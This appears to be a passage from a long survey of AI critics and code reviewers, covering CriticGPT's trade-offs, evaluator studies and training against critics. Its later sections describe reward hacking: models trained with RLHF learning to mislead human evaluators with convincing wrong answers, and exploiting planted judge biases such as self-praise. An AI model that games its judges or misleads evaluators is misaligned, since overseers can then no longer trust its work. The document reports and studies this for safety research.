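Throughout their work on CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues found that a critique with more claims was more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain a nitpick. Models that invented bugs more often also tended to catch more real ones.

One likely reason is that a critic is more confident about some suspected flaws than others. If it reports the most likely flaws first, each comment is less likely to be right than the one before. After the comment on `startswith()` in the `/safedir` function, the critic had little important left to report, so a longer critique could only add points such as the wording of error messages.

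A longer critique is also more likely to contain an error simply because it makes more comments. Suppose that each comment has a 20% chance of being false, independently of the others. A critique with two comments then has a 36% chance of containing at least one false comment, and a critique with five has a 67% chance. This matters for interpreting the CriticGPT results because raters were asked whether a critique contained at least one nitpick or fake problem. By that measure, a longer critique looks worse even if its comments are just as reliable.

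One of CriticGPT's published critiques contains both a useful comment and a poor one. A programmer had written two functions, one to encrypt a string and one to decrypt it. The useful comment was that the decryption function returned raw bytes instead of the original text, which is a real defect. The poor one was that the encryption function assumed its input was a string, although the task had specified a string.

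### CriticGPT's trade-off curve

McAleese and colleagues measured the trade-off on bugs that people had already found in ChatGPT's answers. They adjusted the length bonus in their search procedure to produce critiques averaging two, three, four or five comments. As the share of critiques that raters judged comprehensive rose, so did the share containing nitpicks or invented bugs.

ChatGPT, prompted to act as a critic, had the highest rate of nitpicks and invented bugs. CriticGPT's rate was substantially lower, but still well above that of human contractors working alone. Contractors working with CriticGPT had a lower rate than CriticGPT but a higher one than unaided contractors. Human critiques probably contained fewer of these errors partly because they were shorter. In the training data, critiques by people averaged 126 tokens, compared with 310 for critiques by models. But unaided contractors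 also caught far fewer of the inserted bugs.

CriticGPT was also briefer than ChatGPT, which averaged four to seven comments at the same four search settings. A fair comparison therefore has to hold comprehensiveness constant, as the curve allows, because otherwise a critic will gain an advantage merely by writing less.

Developers cannot tell from the curve which setting is best for training. To find out, they would have to collect a separate set of human ratings at each setting, train an author model on each set and compare the models. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive. The best setting depends partly on how often false critiques mislead evaluators, and OpenAI acknowledged that its trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after reading such critiques.

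Developers can also choose which critiques to send to people. When McAleese and colleagues prioritized tasks whose critiques had high reward-model scores, people were more likely to find a problem and saw fewer invented ones. But these improvements don't account for flaws in the remaining tasks, which nobody reviews.

### When a comment is worth making

For OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues expressed the choice as an expected value. The reviewer should favour comments that maximize

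P(correct) × *C*<sub>saved</sub> − *C*<sub>check</sub> − P(incorrect) × *C*<sub>false alarm</sub>

*C*<sub>saved</sub> is the cost that a correct comment avoids, *C*<sub>check</sub> is the cost of having a person check a comment, and *C*<sub>false alarm</sub> is the damage from an incorrect comment.

Trębacz and colleagues give no values for these costs, so the following ones are only illustrative. Suppose that catching a bug now saves 60 minutes of later work, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If *p* is the chance that the comment is correct, its value in minutes is

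60*p* − 5 − 10(1 − *p*) = 70*p* − 15

The comment breaks even at *p* = 15/70, or about 21%. A reviewer with four possible comments on a change might face these values:

| Chance that the comment is correct | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 90% | +48 minutes |
| 60% | +27 minutes |
| 40% | +13 minutes |
| 10% | −8 minutes |

Posting the first three comments saves 88 minutes, and adding the fourth reduces the saving to 80. The four comments have an average precision of 50%, well above the break-even point, so a developer who checked only the average would not see that the fourth comment loses time. Posting only the first comment would raise expected precision to 90% but save just 48 minutes, so following the rule does not mean making precision as high as possible.

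The threshold also depends on how serious the flaw is. If a security hole would take ten hours to deal with later, a comment about it breaks even at about a 2.5% chance of being correct. A comment that is certain to be correct but saves only 2 minutes is a net loss of 3 minutes, because it takes 5 to check. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about style comments, using the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

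The formula scores each comment separately, but false alarms have a cumulative effect. People who see too many stop reading the comments, and then even the correct ones no longer help. One way to allow for this is to count more minutes lost per false alarm. Raising the figure from 10 minutes to 30 raises the break-even probability from 21% to 39%. *CR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for code review agents, reports feedback from engineers indicating that noisy comments reduce productivity and hold back adoption. Trębacz and colleagues put precision first for this reason and accepted a modest loss of recall.

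Users can adjust the balance by instructing the same model to report only the most critical and certain problems, or to share as many findings as it can. A team can put its preference in a file in the repository, so a payment system can have a different threshold from a personal notebook. Better models and tools can reduce both missed flaws and false alarms. GPT-5.1-Codex, with repository access and special scaffolding, had higher precision and higher recall than GPT-5.

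### Why rare flaws produce many false alarms

Even an accurate reviewer will raise mostly false alarms if serious flaws are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 code changes are seriously flawed, and that a reviewer flags 80% of the flawed changes and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 40 flawed changes and 95 sound ones, so only about 30% of its flags are right.

| Flawed changes flagged | Sound changes flagged | Share of flags that are right |
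|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 (80%) | 95 of 950 (10%) | 30% |
| 50 of 50 (100%) | 95 of 950 (10%) | 34% |
| 40 of 50 (80%) | 19 of 950 (2%) | 68% |

Reducing the false-alarm rate to 2% would more than double the precision, while catching every flaw would barely raise it. With the example figures above, a flag that is right 30% of the time is worth reading, but it stops being so once lost trust raises the required accuracy to 39%.

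By the same arithmetic, a benchmark with many flawed items can greatly overstate how precise a reviewer will be in everyday use. If half of the 1,000 changes were flawed, the original reviewer would flag 400 flawed changes and 50 sound ones, and 89% of its flags would be right.

### What OpenAI's reviewer did in use

OpenAI's reviewer checks more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, as well as every pull request within the company. When it left a comment, authors changed their code in response 52.7% of the time. More than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

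The 52.7% doesn't measure precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment about an unimportant problem or make a harmless change in response to a wrong one. But it suggests that about half the comments seemed worth acting on, far above the illustrative break-even point. The reactions are weaker evidence, since people choose whether to leave one. Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, but they describe no comparison group, and other changes in how the teams worked could have contributed.

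In the human ratings of comments on open-source projects, GPT-5, given a default prompt and only the changed lines, found many high-impact problems but also raised many false alarms. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained for a higher ratio of useful comments to noise, was less likely to make incorrect or unimportant comments.

These are a developer's measurements of its own product, and they provide little information about the changes on which the reviewer made no comment. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. That mistake is more dangerous with a reviewer tuned for precision, which may have detected a possible flaw but left it out because its confidence was below the threshold.

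### How other reviewers compare

Independent studies in 2026 found that AI code reviewers produced a lot of noise. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,109 GitHub pull requests and found that 12 of 13 review agents had an average signal ratio below 60%, meaning that more than 40% of their output was noise. Developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) complained about both sides of the trade-off. 54% said AI comments were incomplete at least half the time, and 53% said they were too long or complex that often. To improve precision, 55% gave the AI reviewer instructions specific to their repository or team.

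The precision that tool makers report varies with the benchmark. CodeAnt AI, which sells a code reviewer, published results from a benchmark run by another company, Martian. That benchmark judges comments largely by whether developers act on them. Across eleven tools, precision ranged from 26.6% for GitHub Copilot to 62.3% for an extended version of Qodo. CodeAnt AI's own tool scored 52.2%, and Claude's code reviewer scored 37.3%. On Qodo's own benchmark in March 2026, Claude's reviewer and Qodo's extended version both had a precision of 79%. The two benchmarks may have tested different versions of the tools, but they also define a correct comment differently, so their figures are not comparable.

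Discarding comments is also an easy way to improve precision. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, a study of eight cases, points out that stricter filtering raises precision, but the findings it drops don't appear in the report. To guard against this, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) uses 584 pull requests that each contain a known defect, and separately measures the share of those defects that a reviewer finds and the share of its comments that are actionable.

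The wording of the request can also shift the balance. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) compared three prompts on six AI reviewers. The reviewers rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, 14.0% when they also had to explain it, and 16.0% when they had to propose a fix too. They accepted about 1% of faulty programs with all three prompts, so they raised more false alarms while catching almost no additional flaws. A request for a fix may push a model to find something to repair, much as CriticGPT's search forced it to comment on another line.

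Those percentages depend on the labels, and many of the programs counted as falsely rejected turned out to be defective. In a further comparison on correct programs, the false rejection rate was 3.7% for a bare verdict and 5.9% for the full request. The full request still raised the rate, but the absolute level was nearly two-thirds lower than before.

### False alarms that describe real defects

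A closer look at individual complaints suggests that AI reviewers' false alarms have changed since CriticGPT. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches for Django, a Python web framework. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes an AI code-review tool, though not for the models' developer. All the patches had passed a benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong and 35 correct according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels.

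Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does. The reviewers could read the repository and run code. Across the nine combinations of model and effort, they rejected between 6% and 20% of correct patches and accepted between 45% and 78% of wrong ones. Misses were much more common than in the study of explanations and fixes, probably because tests had already removed the obvious failures here.

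Shen and colleagues counted 1,162 wrong patches among 6,973 Django patches that had passed the original tests, or 16.7%. At that rate, the measured errors imply the following precision:

| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches rejected | Share of rejections that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 18 of 55 | 2 of 35 | 53% |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 29 of 55 | 2 of 35 | 65% |
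| Haiku 5.5, medium | 20 of 55 | 7 of 35 | 27% |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 27 of 55 | 4 of 35 | 46% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because one or two more false alarms would change it considerably. But extra effort could reduce missed flaws without adding false alarms. Opus caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low effort without rejecting more correct ones, and Haiku caught more wrong patches and rejected fewer correct ones at high effort than at medium.

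Across all nine combinations, the reviewers rejected correct patches 27 times. Shen and colleagues had language models classify the main complaint in each case:

| Main complaint | Rejections |
|---|---|
| A real defect that the project's official fix also has | 18 |
| A real defect outside what the task asked for | 5 |
| A real defect within the task | 1 |
| A defect that does not exist | 1 |
| Impossible to verify from the material | 2 |

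Only one complaint was clearly a false critique. In most, the reviewer had found something wrong but demanded more than the accepted solution provides. No person checked the classification, so the exact counts are uncertain. If the pattern holds, teams could reduce false alarms more by stating clearly what a change must do than by training the reviewer to invent fewer bugs.

Many of the misses were also matters of judgment. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the tested defect but passed the patch anyway. Some of these decisions may have been right, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the task description may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. A pass or fail verdict alone doesn't show whether the reviewer noticed the defect, so teams can keep more information by setting a low threshold for mentioning a problem and a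 higher one for blocking the change.

### Why a training checker can be more sensitive

Developers also use automatic checks to score a model's code during training, where false alarms have different consequences. Trębacz and colleagues want such a checker to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept that it will be over-sensitive. No engineer has to read the flaws it reports or decide whether to trust it again. If it rejects a sound answer, training loses one useful example, but the author model can produce others.

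Suppose a checker rejects 95% of flawed answers and, at random, 30% of sound ones. If each accepted answer gets a reward of 1, flawed answers average 0.05 and sound ones 0.70, so training still strongly favours sound answers. But engineers would probably switch off the same checker if it reviewed their code, because it would raise false alarms on 30% of their sound changes.

Developers can also give a training checker details about the task that a deployed reviewer lacks, so it can check whether the code follows the instructions exactly without guessing at intent. A deployed reviewer often has an incomplete description and a codebase whose conventions are still changing. Code that looks like a bug may be intentional, so the reviewer has to avoid presenting a guess about the author's intent as fact.

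Training can tolerate false alarms only up to a point. The example above assumes that they occur at random, but consistent false alarms teach the author model to avoid whatever triggers them. CriticGPT complained that the `/safedir` function opened files only for reading. If a training checker always rejected code for that reason, the author model would learn to request unnecessary write access, making the function less safe.

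Trębacz and colleagues warn that an author model trained too hard to pass a checker may write overly cautious or stylized code that frustrates users. They therefore treat building a reviewer for people to use as a separate training task, instead of deploying the checker used in training, and they monitor how well that reviewer grades code from their own models.

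## Putting critiques in front of human evaluators

A person who reads a critique can reject its false alarms, but they can also believe them, or stop looking for flaws at the end of the list. Testing a critic therefore requires comparing how well people judge with and without it. Researchers at OpenAI ran two such experiments, on summaries in 2022 and on code in 2024, and in both, people reported more flaws with a critic's help. The researchers' side experiments on choosing between two answers, the judgment that RLHF often depends on, were much less encouraging.

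### Finding flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to list every flaw in a summary of a text they had not seen before. Each question had three summaries: one by the author model, one by a person trying to write a good summary, and one that the same person made misleading on purpose. Six contractors worked on each question, with two reviewing each summary, one with help and one without.

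For help, contractors saw up to eight critiques from the model that had also written the first summary, ordered by the model's own helpfulness score. They could copy a critique into their list with one click and edit it there. They had no time limit.

Contractors who saw AI critiques reported about 50% more flaws than those who didn't. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the contractors also found more major and critical ones. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted, so they may not have been checking them. The misleading summaries can be used to test this, because their writers judged whether each reported flaw was valid.

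| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which contractors reported a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Intended flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid, misleading summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws reported per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

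The paper's headline is that contractors found intended flaws 50% more often, but going from 27% to 45% is a rise of two-thirds. The share of valid reports hardly changed, so the critic did not make people noticeably less careful. But they reported more flaws overall, so invalid reports also rose, from roughly 0.2 per summary without critiques to 0.4 with them (the last row divided by the one above it).

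The number of critiques also affects how many flaws evaluators find. In an earlier trial, contractors found 0.74 flaws per summary unaided, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight. The average time was close to six minutes in all three conditions.

The task was easy for people, and the critic had learned from critiques written by the same pool of contractors. Saunders and colleagues describe the effect as the model making their contractors more careful. This is useful, but it is a weaker result than showing that a critic lets people judge work they could not judge without it.

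### Reviewing code with CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues tested code review with experienced contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT. The contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, could run the code and consult manuals, and declined only 4% of tasks. In the assisted condition, they started with a form containing CriticGPT's critique and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add others.

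Other contractors then compared critiques of the same code side by side. They could see a description of the known bug but not who had written each critique. On naturally occurring bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critique to an unaided person's 62.8% of the time, and an assisted person's critique to an unaided person's 60.4% of the time. On inserted bugs, they preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

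OpenAI announced the 60.4% result by saying that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The figure measures how often raters preferred a critique written with CriticGPT's help to one written without it, not how often people's judgments were right or how much their accuracy rose. CriticGPT alone did at least as well, so adding a person did not produce critiques that raters liked better overall.

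Contractors mainly filtered CriticGPT's comments, often keeping them unchanged or deleting them and less often editing them or adding new ones. The resulting critiques were much more comprehensive than those by unaided people. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but had a lower rate of nitpicks and invented bugs. Without a person, CriticGPT's search settings could not make its critiques as comprehensive while keeping that rate as low.

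The unaided contractors were a fair sample of the people who rate ChatGPT's code, though McAleese and colleagues don't claim that they were the best available reviewers. The researchers think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular libraries, followed by the difficulty of the bugs. Some of the critic's advantage may therefore come from writing longer reviews. Comparing it with unaided reviewers who were told to list more problems would show how much.

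### Answers already rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT, without its search procedure, on a large set of answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless. CriticGPT had been trained only on code, but most of these answers were not about code. When the critique named a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers.

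The two percentages describe different groups of answers, because the 24% covers only those in which the critic named a problem. If the critic named a problem in 500 of 1,000 answers, people would downgrade 120, twice the 60 they would downgrade after a second look at all 1,000. If it named a problem in only 250, they would downgrade 60, the same number as after the second look, but they would have reviewed a quarter as many answers. In that case the critic would be saving labour rather than revealing flaws that people miss.

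These answers also had no reference flaws, so a contractor who believed a false critique would count towards the 24% just like one who recognized a real error. Asking contractors directly whether the critique found a problem may also encourage them to agree. The test does show that a critic can change people's minds about work that has already passed inspection, even outside the field it trained on, but it is unclear how often they were right to change their minds. Experts could find out by judging the downgraded answers without seeing the critiques.

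### Choosing the better answer

Before their main experiment, Saunders and colleagues tried using critiques to help contractors compare answers. They measured how closely a single contractor's choices matched the combined judgment of five unaided people. Critiques written by people improved the match significantly, but the gains from model-written critiques were small enough to be noise. These results suggest that good critiques can help with comparisons and that the 2022 model's critiques were not yet good enough. The team dropped the design because it needed so much labelling.

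McAleese and colleagues used a firmer standard by pairing two programs for the same hard competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors saw one critique of each program and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The critiques did not significantly change their accuracy. The researchers suspected a mismatch in computing power, since they had sampled many solutions to build each pair but gave the critic only one attempt at each program.

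I think the effect of critiques also depends on the evaluator's task. True comments help people list the flaws in one program, and false ones do limited damage. But when people choose between two programs, a false comment on the correct one can cancel out a true comment on the other. A critic that always reports flaws will then give the evaluator complaints about both programs and little reason to prefer either.

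This null result comes from an early critic that couldn't run code, so it is poor evidence about 2026 critics. More recent work is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people answered questions about scientific and technological discoveries and then read a debate between AI models. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. On related subtopics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that change was far from statistically significant. Weaker AI models acting as judges did not improve.

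In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped AI judges in three of five pairings of a strong author model with a weaker judge. The judges had to decide whether solutions to code and logic problems were correct. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge did much less checking once it had the critic's opinion. People may behave differently, but they also risk relying on a critique when it should prompt them to check the work themselves.

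### When the AI is wrong

Neither OpenAI study measured how often false critiques led people to mislabel answers. In the closest controlled test, from Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant had searched the web, chosen quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. Ten separate groups of raters saw different amounts of this work, and one of those groups saw none of it.

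The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. The assistant's verdict was right on only about 60% of them, so raters often saw wrong advice. The table compares seven of the conditions with unaided rating, and "no clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
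|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Higher | Lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Two full arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

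Showing raters evidence, reasoning and a verdict helped most when the AI was right, raising accuracy to 86%. It was also among the most harmful forms of help when the AI was wrong, even though the instructions had warned raters several times that the material might mislead them. Selected evidence alone gave the best balance. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and moved from 61.5% to 64.0% when it was wrong. A verdict alone also helped when it was right, but raters who saw a wrong one did somewhat worse than unaided raters, though the difference was not statistically significant. The opposing arguments did no harm, but they were so long that raters may have ignored them.

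In a later round, raters from the same pool had more practice and were considerably better at the task without help. Seeing evidence alone no longer helped them, and seeing evidence together with reasoning, a verdict and a stated confidence level made them less accurate than unaided raters.

A critique is closer to the full package than to bare evidence, because it states a conclusion and argues for it. These results suggest giving the evaluator something to test. For the `/safedir` function, the critic could supply the path `/safedir_evil/report.txt`, and the evaluator could run the function on it. A test would also expose the false critique, because an evaluator who tried `/safedir/../etc/passwd` would see the function refuse it. However, Jain and colleagues tested verdicts on facts, and nobody in their experiment read a false critique of a program.

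Wrong advice does not always make people less accurate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini ranked as most likely, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model's confidence was low. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The gain came mostly from people adopting correct suggestions, and there was little sign that the help made them better at catching the model's mistakes.

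Both studies also suggest limiting the damage by asking people only about cases where the AI is unsure. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and used a majority vote of raters with evidence for the rest. This combination was right on 91.3% of sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. They chose the confidence cut-off on the same data, so the gain may be somewhat smaller elsewhere. In Xu and colleagues' broader set of tasks, splitting cases in a similar way between the AI and unaided people gained only 0.4 points, partly because the model was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

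### Stopping at the end of the list

A critique with no false comments can still mislead by drawing attention away from the problems it leaves out. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) measured this with 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, who reviewed small programs containing planted problems. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a GPT-4 review, and some from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had prepared this last kind of review but presented it as automatically generated. Each condition had 24 reviews of the same programs.

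Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised. They found a median of 50% of the planted problems with GPT-4's review, exactly as they did without it. GPT-4's reviews had already listed 42% on average, so the developers added very little. If a reviewer who finds 50% alone worked independently of a critic that finds 42%, the two together would find

1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.42) = 71%

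The real figure would be lower even if the developers put in full effort, since people and models both tend to find the easy problems. But a result of 50% means the critic's contribution had mostly replaced the developers' own. The developers' comments also clustered on the lines that GPT-4 had mentioned. Across all 24 reviews, their comments covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 in the reviews that started from scratch.

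GPT-4 missed a planted bug that made a program convert numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. Its review of another piece of code called the logic sound and suggested adding explanatory comments. Developers who started from GPT-4's reviews reported more issues, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Neither they nor the developers who received the complete list saved time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

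A clean review becomes dangerous when people treat the critic's silence as approval, because the pair can then catch only what the critic catches. By the same arithmetic, a reviewer who finds 50% of problems alone would do worse with a critic that finds 42%. A critic that finds 90% would still help that reviewer, but nobody would look for the remaining 10%. So the warning by Trębacz and colleagues against treating a clean review as a guarantee applies even to a very good critic.

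Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after the person has submitted their own. The person still searches for flaws independently, but the automatic review no longer saves them time. Developers of review tools could limit the lost time by doing this for only a random sample of code changes, which would also show what the critic tends to miss.

It would be unwise to rely on evaluators to notice an AI's influence on them. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 participants accepted or rejected real code changes after seeing an AI's recommendation. Some recommendations came with review comments, and some also had explanations attached to particular lines. Participants who saw only the recommendation often followed it, yet none of them gave agreement with the AI as a reason. Agreement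 was highest, at 89%, when comments were added. Adding line-by-line explanations produced the most trust but less agreement than comments alone, perhaps because the detail gave people more to question. The study measured agreement rather than correct decisions, so it can't show which format led to better reviews.

### Whether critics' help trains a better model

Mistakes that evaluators share do more harm in training data than mistakes they make independently. Suppose five evaluators each have a 30% chance of misjudging an answer. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only 16% of the time. But if all five believe the same false critique, they will all be wrong, and their agreement will make the rating look reliable.

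*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) contains a small example of such convergence. Four people who rated a research paper from the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper and four raters are too few to show whether the critique anchored people or simply gave them all the same information. In either case, closer agreement among assisted evaluators does not prove that their ratings are better.

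McAleese and colleagues recognized this risk. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data and so to a better author model, but noted that critics might replace some human biases with new, consistent ones. A direct test would compare an author model trained on critic-assisted ratings with one trained on unassisted ratings, but they considered this too expensive, as they had with the search settings. Saunders and colleagues had also left training on assisted ratings as a next step. OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was starting to use critics like CriticGPT in its labelling work, but production use does not provide a controlled comparison.

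A good version of the experiment would give both groups of evaluators the same number of paid hours, since a critic that slows people down reduces the number of ratings. It would score the final models with hidden tests or with experts who see no critiques, because evaluators who miss the same flaws as the critic would also miss those it had taught the author model to keep. It would also train a third model on the critic's judgments alone. CriticGPT's critiques were as comprehensive when it worked alone as when it worked with a person, so only that comparison would show whether human filtering is worth its cost.

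## Training an author model on a critic's verdicts

Developers can also reward the author model directly with a critic's score, without human scoring. A critic can grade every answer at every step of training, which no team of evaluators could do. But this also gives the author model thousands of chances to learn what raises the critic's score, including features unrelated to the quality of the work. *Overoptimization* means training against an imperfect score until the score rises while real quality stalls or falls.

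### Why training selects for a judge's errors

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

A critic is biased when it consistently rewards some feature of the text other than quality, such as a confident tone. Noise is error that varies unpredictably from one grading to the next.

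Random errors in a critic's verdicts do little lasting harm. An answer that gets a lucky grade once is no more likely to get one next time, so the errors roughly cancel out over many training steps. Bias doesn't cancel out, because the author model can raise its score again by repeating whatever feature the critic favors. Suppose a critic adds 0.2 to the score whenever the author model calls its answer thorough. A careful answer worth 0.7 without that claim scores 0.7, while a weaker answer worth 0.6 with the claim scores 0.8, so training makes the claim more likely.

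Early in training, the author model can often raise its score by doing better work, so score and quality rise together. Once the easy improvements run out, it can still easily raise its score by adding a sentence of self-praise. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as the stage when average bias is rising and average true quality is not.

A judge's accuracy before the author model is trained is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. Suppose a judge accepts every bad answer that opens with a neat summary and rejects all the others. If 5% of bad answers open that way, the judge wrongly accepts 5%. If training makes that opening ten times as common among bad answers, the judge will wrongly accept 50%, even though it has not changed.

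Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern for reward models in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022). As Yang, Guo and colleagues recount in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the "gold" reward, which stood in for real quality, rose and then fell as training against the reward model continued.

### When the author model learns to convince people

An author model that exploits a reward model might still fail to fool a person. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They used two tasks with known answers, so they could check the evaluators' judgments as well as the model's answers. In the reading task, the author model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python solution, which counted as correct only if it passed every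 benchmark test for that problem (34 on average).

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. One had learned from people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

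Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with Python experience then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 minutes for each program. They could write and run their own tests on the programs, and they earned more money for correct judgments. Each task had 250 questions.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
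|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of answers that evaluators approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in that row cannot be due to a change in which questions it failed.

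The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. One of these passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to check by reading. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued consistently for its answer, while the earlier model sometimes contradicted itself.

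Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with rewards for true correctness and had people judge 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. In the reading task, evaluators often marked themselves unsure, because training had rewarded the choice of answer and not the explanation. The contrast suggests that the model's misleading behavior came more from the faulty reward than from reinforcement learning itself.

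The programming result follows partly from the reward, which the researchers designed to copy the evaluators' habit of running a few simple tests. The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying because those preferences came from ordinary users with no connection to the task. Both author models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators had only minutes and no critic. The study therefore doesn't show how many of these errors a good critique would have exposed.

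Wen and colleagues tried an automatic detector called a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the newly trained model.

### Reproducing hacking with planted biases

Much training on open-ended tasks now uses rubrics, which in this setting are lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If *w*<sub>*k*</sub> is the weight of criterion *k* and *s*<sub>*k*</sub> is 1 when the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise, then

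*R* = Σ *w*<sub>*k*</sub>*s*<sub>*k*</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>*k*</sub>

Breaking a verdict into small questions makes it easier to inspect, but the author model can learn to satisfy each criterion cheaply.

In ordinary training, researchers can't observe true quality, and a judge has many biases at once. Wang and colleagues therefore planted one known bias at a time. A normal judge scored each answer, and a second judge added 0.5 if the answer had the feature that the bias favored. The normal judge's score alone stood in for true quality. The four features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format.

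A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on instruction following and health questions, learned to exploit the planted bias in six of the eight combinations. It did not learn to add blessings in instruction following or to use the special format in health answers, perhaps because it rarely produced them in those tasks.

The table shows how long the other six took. The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was less common in good answers than in poor ones.

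| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

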